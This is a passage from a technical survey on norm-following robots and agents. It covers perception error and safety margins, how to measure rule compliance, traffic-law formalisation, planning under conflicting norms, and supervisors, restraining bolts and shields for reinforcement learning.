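In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule at step 3 of each run. They turned the sign white and required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the rule took effect. In 112 of those, the sign had been green, so the change turned a lawful position into a violation. Under the repair duty, the arm moved the cube out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases, and the cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of all 400 runs. An auditor who had only the final rules and the cube's positions would wrongly blame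 the agent for the 112 cases in which the position had been lawful, so the log must also record which rules were in force at each step.

### False terms and safety margins

Waldner and colleagues compared where the system predicted each push would leave the cube with where it actually came to rest.

| | Error | Share of a cell's width |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.9 cm | 14% |
| Mean | 3.1 cm | 23% |
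| 90th percentile | 6.7 cm | 50% |
| 99th percentile | 19.0 cm | 143% |

A cube in the middle of a cell beside the centre cell is about 2 cm from the forbidden area, so an average error in that direction puts the cube across the boundary.

Errors also create duties that should not exist. On 129 occasions, the law-following agent came under a duty to move the cube out of the centre. On 68 of those occasions, the cube was not in the centre cell. The agent had to do extra work to repair a violation it had not committed, and the compliance rate does not include that work.

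A safety margin reduces the first problem. When the planner treated the cube as 4 cm larger on every side, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the agent reached the goal more often. Waldner and colleagues tried several widths but left choosing the best one to future work.

The average error is a poor guide to the right width because a run contains many pushes and one bad push can break the rule. If pushes are independent and each has a 10% chance of missing by more than 6.7 cm, the chance of at least one such miss in ten pushes is 65%. Only some misses are towards the forbidden cell, but a margin equal to the mean error of 3.1 cm would be too small for many of those.

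On this grid, however, the largest errors are too big for a margin to cover. The cube is 9 cm wide and the cells are 13.3 cm wide, so with a margin above 4.3 cm the cube cannot pass the centre without hanging over the outer edge of the grid. A 19 cm margin would rule out every position on the grid. If the necessary margin does not fit, the designer has to improve perception, find the situations that produce the large errors, or accept a stated rate of violations.

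Waldner and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to deal with the largest errors. In its simplest form, a designer who wants 99% coverage records 199 errors and uses the 198th smallest as the margin. The next error will then be within the margin with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of errors, provided it arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones. Adding a margin changes the routes the agent takes, so the designer should measure the errors again afterwards. The guarantee is an average over all situations, so errors could still be larger beside the forbidden cell.

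The method also works for categories. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes versions that produce a set of labels containing the true label with a chosen level of confidence. A ward robot could stay out of a room unless the set for that room contained only the label "free".

A repair duty needs its margin in the opposite direction from the prohibition on entering. To avoid entering, the planner should treat the robot as larger than it is. But if that enlarged outline also triggered the duty to alert the nurse, a robot waiting just outside the door would keep interrupting her. The duty should apply only when the robot is past the threshold by more than its likely position error, unless a missed alert is much worse than a false one.

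### One rule, several measurements

Even with perfect sensors, someone must decide what "in the centre cell" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under four definitions, on only the rule against entering the centre. The definitions combined two choices, which were whether the cube counted as inside when its centre was inside or when any part of it was, and whether the test covered its whole path or only the places where it came to rest between pushes.

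| Agent | Any part, whole path | Any part, at rest | Centre, whole path | Centre, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following | 65.5% | 83.3% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Penalised | 44.8% | 49.7% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Unconstrained | 11.3% | 13.0% | 13.8% | 35.2% |

The law-following agent's score varies by 32.3 points depending on the definition, which is more than it would gain from perfect perception. The three agents rank in the same order in every column, so the experiment is good evidence that the rules improve compliance. It supports a specific compliance rate only when the rate is stated with its definition. The runs also depend on the definition used in planning, since an agent that had to keep only the cube's centre out of the forbidden cell would probably push the cube closer to it.

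As with reaching through the doorway, the right definition usually depends on the rule's purpose. Any contact at any time matters if the centre cell contains wet paint, but only the resting place matters if the cell is a parking bay that must stay free.

The result also depends on the unit of counting. The system's log counts decisions instead of runs, and the cube was outside the centre for 91.1% of the decisions made while the prohibition was in force.

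### Putting numbers into traffic law

Maierhofer and colleagues point out that traffic laws are often imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings in detail, so its designers can replace vague terms with numbers. In their formalisation, a car is in congestion if at least three cars ahead in its lane are going no faster than 10 km/h. "Slightly higher speed" means a difference of less than 20 km/h. A car is at a standstill if its speed is at most 0.01 m/s, while Lin and colleagues set that limit at 0.1 m/s.

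The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a safe distance without saying how large it is. In response, Rizaldi and Immler (2026), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, give a definition with a machine-checked proof. The formula used by Maierhofer and colleagues, which builds on related earlier work, is

d = v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + vt.

Here v is the car's speed, a is how hard it can brake, and t is its reaction time. v_f and a_f are the speed and braking of the car in front. The formula adds the car's braking distance to the distance it covers before the brakes respond, then subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. A proof can show that the formula follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to choose the values of a, a_f and t.

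Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Lin and colleagues assume the following car brakes at 6 m/s² and reacts in 0.4 seconds. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), a rule for automated lane keeping, sets a minimum time gap that depends only on the car's own speed. *MakSafe* (2026) requires a time to collision of more than 2 seconds at the current speeds. The table compares the distances for a car travelling at 60 km/h.

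| Measurement | Car in front also at 60 km/h | Car in front standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, with Maierhofer and colleagues' values | 5.7 m | 18.9 m |
| Same formula, with Lin and colleagues' values for the following car | 16.6 m | 29.8 m |
| UN Regulation No 157 time gap | 26.7 m | 26.7 m |
| Time to collision above 2 seconds | any gap | 33.3 m |

Time to collision is the most lenient measure in the first case and the strictest in the second, so a designer cannot ensure safety just by picking a "strict" measure. At equal speeds, time to collision allows a car to drive a metre behind another because it does not account for the car in front braking. The regulation's time gap does not depend on the speed of the car in front, but it is easy to test.

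Maierhofer and colleagues also applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 62.92% kept a safe distance throughout, even though the values they chose permit very short gaps. Stricter values would lower that figure for the same driving.

The result also depends on which car counts as the one in front. In an example from *MakSafe*, a car about to change lanes will have a different vehicle ahead in each lane. Moving into the left lane is safe because the vehicle there is travelling at the same speed, while moving into the right lane violates the rule. The program therefore has to identify "the car in front" separately for each plan.

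A formula can also yield a number instead of a yes or no. For "always keep at least the safe distance", this number, called robustness, is the smallest difference between the actual gap and the required one at any time during the drive. A robustness of 4 m means the car always had at least 4 m to spare. Requiring a minimum robustness is another way of setting a safety margin. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that there are other ways to derive numbers from a legal requirement. In its framework, vehicles that meet the requirement can pursue their own goals and need not maximise robustness. This is sensible because a car that always tried to enlarge its gap would hold up everyone behind it.

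### Writing the measurement into the rule

Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended. UNECE did much of this in the 2021 regulation. It gives the required gap at each speed, with a minimum of 2 m, and explains how to calculate values between those listed. During an evasive manoeuvre, the car must not cross the lane marking, and crossing is measured from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. The car's sensors must have a range of at least 46 m ahead, and a testing service verifies this range.

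Other rules are less specific. The Austrian government web page *Safety distance* (oesterreich.gv.at) says that drivers overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 m in built-up areas and 2 m elsewhere, but when they pass other vehicles the distance need only be appropriate to the traffic. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on manufacturers' safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service. This approach probably leaves more of the measurements to manufacturers, so it is more important that they write them down.

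*No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) criticizes designers for typically scattering traffic rules implicitly through a vehicle's software, and argues for stating them explicitly in one place. If 99% of the ward robot's position errors on the ward are below 6 cm, the entry for a single rule might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The robot must not be inside a room during treatment unless a nurse has called it in |
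| "Inside" | Any part of the robot, including its arm and tray, is past the corridor side of the door frame at any point on its path |
| "Treatment" | The estimated probability that treatment is under way is above 1% |
| Planning margin | Keep every part at least 6 cm short of the door frame |
| Trigger for alerting the nurse | Some part is more than 6 cm past the door frame, uncalled, during treatment |
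| Unit of compliance | One visit to a room |

For every verdict, the robot should log the rule that applied, the terms it relied on, and the readings behind them. Someone can then compare a sample of entries with what happened. In the cube experiment, Waldner and colleagues identified the 68 false repair duties using the true positions from the simulator. A ward has no such record, so staff would have to check some visits in person.

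The log also helps locate the faulty translation. If the robot disturbed a patient and the log recorded *treatment* as false, the fault is in grounding. If the terms were true but the rule imposed no prohibition, the formula is wrong. If the robot correctly derived that it must stay out but its arm still went through the door, the fault is in how the planner measured "inside" or in the margin it kept.

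## Planning when norms conflict or cannot all be met

A robot may be unable to obey all its norms even if it measures every term in them correctly. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has up to four norms, each weighted by importance.

| Norm | LTL formula (simplified) | Weight |
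|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to a person who is speaking | G(speaking → ¬talk) | 5 |
| Avoid damage to itself | G¬damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | G¬injured | 40,000 |

If we join the formulas with ∧ and choose the policy most likely to satisfy the result, every policy ties at zero. The person makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step, so the chance that the rooms stay clean for 100 steps is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion, and over an endless run it is zero. The method therefore gives no reason to prefer a robot that cleans diligently over one that never moves or one that lets people walk on broken glass.

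Makarova and Abbas avoid this problem by starting from a policy that already satisfies the norm, and say they are "not (yet) concerned with normative conflicts".

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend a norm for as long as it needs to, at a cost. Their method has five steps:

1. **Turn each formula into an automaton.** An automaton has a finite number of states and reads a trace one step at a time. The one for G clean needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". It stays in "intact" while the rooms are clean, moves to "broken" at the first mess, and never leaves. It accepts a trace if it stays in "intact" for ever. More complicated formulas need a more general test, based on which states the automaton visits infinitely often and which only finitely often.
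2. **Combine the automata with the MDP.** Each state of the resulting product MDP records the state of the world and the state of every automaton. The policy can then take the past into account while looking only at the current product state.
3. **Add the option to suspend.** At each step, the robot chooses a physical action and also whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the step and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight.
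4. **Find the regions where the robot can stay for ever while every automaton accepts.** Because the robot can suspend norms, such regions can exist even when the norms conflict.
5. **Minimise the violation cost.** The cost of a run is Σ γᵗcₜ, where cₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t. Value iteration finds the lowest expected cost V(s) from each product state s by repeating the update

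V(s) ← minₐ [c(a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

until the values settle. Here a includes the choices to keep or suspend. The program does this inside the regions from step 4, then for the states that lead to them.

The lowest-cost behaviour inside a region may miss a state that an automaton has to visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz's general remedy is to take a random action occasionally. In practice, they instead kept only the lowest-cost actions and searched again for suitable regions, which worked in every domain they tried.

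At each step while it runs, the robot uses what has actually happened to recompute which norms it suspended and when, choosing the account with the lowest penalty. This lets it recover from an unlucky outcome.

### The cleaning robot's choices

Kasenberg and Scheutz set the discount factor γ to 0.99. When the robot has only the cleaning norm, it sometimes leaves a mess in order to recharge. If its battery ran out, it could never clean again, and the total discounted penalty for a permanently dirty room is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

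In another case, there is a puddle, and vacuuming it up would damage the robot. The puddle evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for damage is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans that up.

Broken glass does not evaporate, and it injures the person whenever they enter the room. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, although this damages the robot at a cost of 200.

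In the last case, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but they may be on the phone. The robot takes one step to reach them, and with probability 0.8 they are still talking when it arrives. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the person knows about the glass they can avoid it, so the robot can leave it there forever at a cost of 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up.

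### How discounting changes the verdict

With a discount factor of 0.999, the interruption carries a penalty of 3.996 and the permanent mess a penalty of 1,000. The total of 1,003.996 is now well above 200, so the robot ought to vacuum up the glass. The verdict changes at a discount factor of about 0.995, although the weights, the glass and the phone call are the same.

This happens because discounting makes later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, putting off the vacuuming by one step reduces the penalty for the damage from 200 to 198 and adds 1 for another step with a dirty floor. The robot gains by waiting, and it faces the same choice at the next step, so it never vacuums. With a factor of 0.999, waiting reduces the damage penalty by only 0.2, which is less than the 1 it adds.

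The discount factor therefore determines how much a lasting violation counts relative to a single one. At 0.99, a permanent violation counts as much as 100 undiscounted steps of violation. If a step lasts ten seconds, that is about 17 minutes. A programmer who shortened the step without adjusting the discount factor could change what the robot ought to do.

Discounting also weakens the most serious norm. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury to a person 528 steps from now counts for less than damage to the robot today. Raising the discount factor reduces this problem, but above 0.999975 the total penalty for a permanently dirty floor exceeds 40,000, so the robot would accept certain injury to a person to prevent it.

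A designer can at least find out at which discount factors the optimal policy changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates a classical theorem about finite MDPs, which implies that the possible discount factors divide into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. If the realistic values all lie in one interval, choosing among them does not affect which policy is optimal.

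Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced discounting to keep the total cost finite, but they say it is debatable whether future wrongs should be discounted. Counting violations only up to a fixed horizon is just as short-sighted. Minimising the average cost per step ignores temporary violations, so a single injury in an endless run would add nothing to the average. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) keeps the norm out of the average by first maximising the probability of satisfying a temporal specification, and then the average reward. But if that probability is zero whatever the agent does, the specification again cannot distinguish between policies.

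A later planner, described in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), counts each broken norm once, without discounting. This suits a ban on injuring people better than a continuing duty. If there is glass on the floor at the start, the norm G clean is already broken, so the robot gains nothing by cleaning up. The designer would have to write a separate duty for each mess, with a time limit. An extension of the planner's language does allow norms that are counted separately for each object.

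### Weights or strict priorities

The 2020 planner gives each norm a priority level and a weight. No number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a higher-priority one, while norms on the same level trade off by weight. In the paper's example, a shopping robot's goal is to leave the shop with an item, but a ban on shoplifting has higher priority. If the robot cannot afford the item, it leaves empty-handed. The robot can also explain its actions by comparing them with the best alternative. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it answers that doing so "would have violated more important rules". The planner can handle stochastic environments, but the explanations work only in deterministic ones.

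In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object to measuring all harms on a single scale. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they find counterintuitive. The cleaning robot's weights likewise make one injury to a person as bad as 200 instances of damage to the robot.

Strict priorities have a serious drawback when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding injury always comes first and staying still would lower the risk of injury by one in a billion, the robot must never move. If avoiding injury instead has a weight of 40,000, that reduction is worth only 0.00004, so the robot would go on cleaning.

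Kolker and colleagues rank moral theories, allowing ties, and compare actions by what the agent could later reproach itself for. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a theory, another action could have avoided the violation, and the chosen action made the violation more likely. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of such an outcome. In their example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company could reproach itself for making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives, but not for researching the drug and failing, because it took a reasonable risk.

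Requiring a minimum probability, as in Xuan and Wang's disinfection example, avoids the need for weights. This works well for two goals if the designer knows what minimum to require, but it does not rank a long list of norms.

### Least-violation motion planning

Motion planning researchers had already faced conflicting rules. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no trajectory satisfies all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers a car that cannot reach its destination without temporarily breaking a rule, such as staying in the right lane. Kasenberg and Scheutz's suspensions resemble the "weighted skipping" in this work, which they extended from finite traces and deterministic environments to infinite traces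 and stochastic environments.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use strict priorities because weights are hard to tune and depend on the situation. However, they point out that under a strict ordering, a plan with violations of (3.005, 100) ranks above one with (3.006, 2), because a difference of 0.001 on the more important rule outweighs any difference on the less important one. They therefore sort violations into bins. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as worse. Two nearly equal violations can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the designer has to place the boundaries where the difference matters.

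In the main example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in lane. Collision has 2 possible levels, progress has 7 and lane-keeping has 4, so a program can combine the three into one number, 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, that ranks outcomes in the same order.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
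|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass with the most progress, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The best manoeuvre has the lowest number. Packing turns strict priorities into weights large enough for the bins, so an ordinary solver can handle them.

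Halder and colleagues assume that the car moves exactly as predicted. If its movement were uncertain, averaging the packed numbers would break the strict ordering. A 10% risk of collision would add 3.2 to the average, less than the 4 for one level of progress, so the planner might accept the risk. The planner would then have to compare the probability of collision separately, before it considers progress.

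*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds ranked goals to MDPs. Its language can express "do A if possible, otherwise B" and say which of two such preferences matters more. If two preferences have two options each, the four acceptable combinations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from best to worst. Complete failure scores 1, and the planner minimises the expected score.

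The designer supplies only a ranking, but the even spacing of the scores affects which risks the agent takes. A policy with a 50% chance of the best combination and a 50% chance of complete failure scores 0.6, the same as a policy that is certain to achieve the third-best combination. A designer who would reject that gamble needs to choose the scores as well as the ranking.

### Cost, unknown probabilities and hidden states

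Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Even if each automaton has only two states, four norms multiply the number of states by up to 16, and the choices to keep or suspend norms multiply the number of actions by 16. With twenty norms, each factor is about a million. The 2020 planner's complexity was still exponential, and Kasenberg and colleagues called it "impractical for nontrivial domains" in a poster.

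Smaller automata help somewhat. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) reduced one automaton for a messaging protocol from 261 states to 21, but their procedure removed no states for some other formulas. For certain patterns that must recur forever, they also build a small automaton directly, which in one case had 11 states, compared with 514 for the best alternative they tested. But their method plans for a single formula, and a product of many small automata still grows exponentially with the number of automata.

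Other planners search only part of the space. Kolker and colleagues use a heuristic to concentrate on promising reachable states, whereas value iteration goes through every state. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) uses a heuristic to find near-optimal routes for robots in large environments when the full task is impossible. Its search takes a fraction of the time and memory of an uninformed one. For a robot with dozens of norms, heuristic search seems more promising than smaller automata, though it may not find the best policy.

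The method also assumes that the robot knows all the transition probabilities, though some verdicts need only a rough estimate of them. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the robot should vacuum up the glass if the person changes rooms at least about once in 40,000 steps. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) allows an action to lead to a set of possible states without giving a probability for each state in the set. A designer could then say that the person makes a mess 20% of the time without saying in which room. The paper leaves cost constraints to future work. Learning agents can instead estimate what they need from experience.

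Finally, Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot sees the whole state. In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) plan for an LTL goal in a POMDP, where no algorithm can always determine the highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal. A common shortcut is to work out which states would allow success if the agent could see them. Zhou and colleagues show that this can mislead a planner, using an example where two states look identical to the agent but an action required in one leads to permanent failure in the other. Success is certain from either state if the agent knows which one it is in, but no single policy guarantees success from both.

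An algorithm can, however, determine whether a policy succeeds with probability 1, because the answer depends only on which states the agent considers possible. Zhou and colleagues find sets of states from which a single policy is certain to succeed, and reward the planner for the probability that the agent is in such a set. This gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

Their planner has one goal and no costs for violations. If the goal combined norms that cannot all be met, the lower bound would be zero under every policy, and the policies would tie again. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weighted violations avoid the tie under uncertain beliefs, but only for one decision at a time. A planner for the ward robot would need to combine the two approaches by defining suspension costs over beliefs and searching over many steps.

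## Training agents to follow norms

Planners need to know how likely each outcome is. When nobody has those figures, an agent can learn by trial and error instead. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, it corrects the estimate:

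Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With a known model, a program can adjust the policy before the agent acts, as *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* does. A ward robot that learns only from penalties has to walk in on some treatments before it learns not to. Designs for norm-following learners therefore differ in what they prevent during training and in what the agent does afterwards.

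### Normative supervisors

Neufeld's normative supervisor puts a theorem prover into the training loop. At each step:

1. A labelling function turns the current state into a list of facts.
2. The supervisor adds the norms, written as defeasible rules, and a strict rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. The theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among the rest. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor offers those that violate the least.

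The supervisor can also guide the agent without restricting its actions, by giving it a penalty whenever the prover can derive that its action was forbidden. The agent keeps a second table of Q-values for these penalties and picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the lowest expected penalty. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling the penalty, for example, doubles the expected penalty of every policy, so their order stays the same.

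Neufeld tested both modes on a small version of Pac-Man. The agent has a duty to be benevolent. Eating a blue ghost earns 200 points, but under the constitutive norms it counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
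| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, actions filtered in the test games | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties, actions filtered in the test games | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Filtering nearly guarantees that the agent takes no forbidden action when a permitted one exists. Pac-Man hit the single ghost in the last row by accident, while eating the pellet that turns ghosts blue. But an agent plays badly if the filter is added only after training, because the filter keeps interrupting the strategy it learned. Neufeld compares it to a driver who reaches a private road before finding out that they may not enter. Penalties teach the agent to plan a different route, but they only encourage compliance. The theorem about the best policy assumes exact Q-values, and penalties alone allowed far more violations than the method in the last row.

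Filtering can also allow an action that breaks no norm now but makes a later violation unavoidable. Alcaraz adds that an agent trained only on reward is badly prepared for states where every action is forbidden, because it has never learned what follows from each violation.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a known weakness. Suppose the ward robot ought to leave room 12 and, if it does not leave, ought to alert the nurse. At each step it can do only one of three things: leave, alert the nurse or carry on with its delivery. The duty to leave therefore strictly implies that the other two actions are forbidden, and this overrides the duty to alert. The robot then receives the same penalty for alerting the nurse as for carrying on with its delivery. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a possible remedy. The problem should not arise when the breach happens in one step and the repair is due in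 the next, provided that the facts include the breach and no other duty requires a different action in that step.

### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt leaves the agent's choice of actions alone and adds to its rewards. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 and named it after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and an automaton for each rule, which the designer has written in a temporal logic for finite traces. At each step:

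1. The agent acts, and the environment returns its usual reward.
2. The bolt reads its sensors and updates each automaton.
3. The bolt adds a reward or penalty that depends on the automata.
4. The agent receives the total, together with the current states of the automata, and updates its Q-values.

The automaton states serve as the agent's memory, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. For example, they record whether the agent has already alerted the nurse. To use a deontic rule, the designer must first describe its violation in temporal logic, including any exceptions.

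With enough exploration, a Q-learning agent that can see the state approaches the policy with the highest total reward. As with any penalty-based method, that policy follows the norms only if the designer sets the penalties high enough. The bolt also doesn't stop the agent from violating norms during training.

Contrary-to-duty obligations fit this design well, because the breach can have its own automaton state. Suppose the bolt deducts 50 points when the robot enters during treatment without a call, and 5 more for every step until it alerts the nurse. Once inside, the robot limits its losses by alerting her immediately. A bonus for the alert would be dangerous. If the bolt gave 60 points for it, the robot would gain a net 10 points from every intrusion it reported immediately, and would learn to break in.

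### Shields

A shield checks each action before it reaches the environment and blocks those that could lead to a violation later, whereas the supervisor derives only what the norms currently forbid. Most shields need a model of the environment, though the agent still does not. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates this model from a simulated grid in which the agent may slip with probability 0.1. A model checker constructs the shield from the lowest achievable probability of ever falling into lava, and the agent then trains without the actions that fail the designer's threshold.

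The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the agent should learn from the action it took, not only from the one it proposed. If the robot proposes to enter a room but the shield makes it wait, and the robot records the harmless result under "enter", it will continue to treat entering as safe.

Unlike penalties and bolts, the shield protects from the first training step, but its protection is only as reliable as the model. The shield also turns the norm into a constraint, so it cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations. The designer has to add a separate rule for what the robot should do if it slips, or the model is wrong, and it ends up in room 12 during treatment.

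### Shields for agents that cannot see the state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields with deep reinforcement learning in POMDPs. The shield ignores probabilities and tracks the set of states the agent may be in. After each action and observation, it updates this set to the states that the agent could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid all forbidden states with certainty and reach the goal with probability 1.

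To build a shield, a designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of forbidden states, the model can include impossible transitions, as long as it also includes every possible one. If the agent must also reach its goal, the model must include only the possible transitions and all of them, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action. Even then, there is no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the goal.

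Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or avoiding patrolling robots. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes for one learning algorithm, averaged across the tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
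| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

If an agent's shield is removed all at once, the agent has never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocked. Removing it gradually exposes the agent to a few of these consequences while the shield still blocks most unsafe actions. The shield also often sped up learning. In the maze, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. But a shield does not guide the agent towards its goal. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, random movement succeeded about 1% of the time without the shield and only 8% with it.

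On the ward, the door sensor can give either reading whether or not treatment is under way, so "treatment" would always remain in the set of possible states and this shield would never let the robot enter uncalled. A signal that never occurs during treatment, such as a nurse pressing an "all clear" button, would rule out "treatment" and let the robot enter.

Later work has addressed both this caution and the amount of computation the shield requires. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) reintroduce probabilities in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They estimate the sensor's error rates from labelled data, put a confidence interval around each, and track all the beliefs consistent with those intervals. Their shield allows an action only if its probability of being safe meets a chosen threshold under every one of those beliefs.

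Suppose the data place the door sensor's accuracy between 85% and 95%, and the robot starts with a 20% probability that treatment is under way. If errors are independent, one "free" reading lowers the probability to between 1.3% and 4.2%, and a second lowers it to between 0.07% and 0.8%. With a limit of 1%, the shield keeps the robot out after one reading and lets it in after two. The guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with a confidence that the designer chooses, provided the true error rates stay within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal report that the version with this guarantee does not scale to their largest models. A version based on sampling needs less computation and scales better, but lacks the guarantee.

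*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the environment into parts and computing a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every partial shield allows it. This cut the computing time for a maze with 257 states from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the new method took 4,601 seconds, while the older one did not finish within the time limit.

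Other recent shields need less prior knowledge, though they were not designed for hidden states in the same way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a learned model that allows for uncertainty in the transition probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as data arrive, but the agent may have to try actions that the current shield blocks in order to improve it. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. The method made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, but the estimate is learned, so it can be wrong, especially early in training.

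### Letting stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies

All these designs take the norms and their exceptions as settled. In Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, several stakeholders can disagree about the exceptions. A designer represents each stakeholder by a set of arguments and a list of which arguments defeat which. After every action, a program called the judge does the following for each norm:

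1. It turns the new state into facts and finds the arguments that those facts support.
2. It combines the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, with the norm itself as one of the arguments.
3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that an accepted argument attacks, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the norm remains undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders may settle it.
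4. If the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied, it returns a violation signal of −1.

For example, suppose an autonomous taxi stops on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi defeats the prohibition. The police's argument that there is a parking spot nearby defeats the company's argument, so the prohibition stands and the taxi has violated it.

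Like Neufeld's penalty-trained agent, the taxi learns expected violations and expected rewards separately, and gives priority to minimizing violations. Suppose a customer is waiting nearby. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 points and one expected violation, driving to the parking spot at 70 km/h has 80 and one, and driving there at the legal 50 km/h has 60 and none. The taxi therefore drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. A variant with a tolerance margin would accept slightly more expected violations for more reward.

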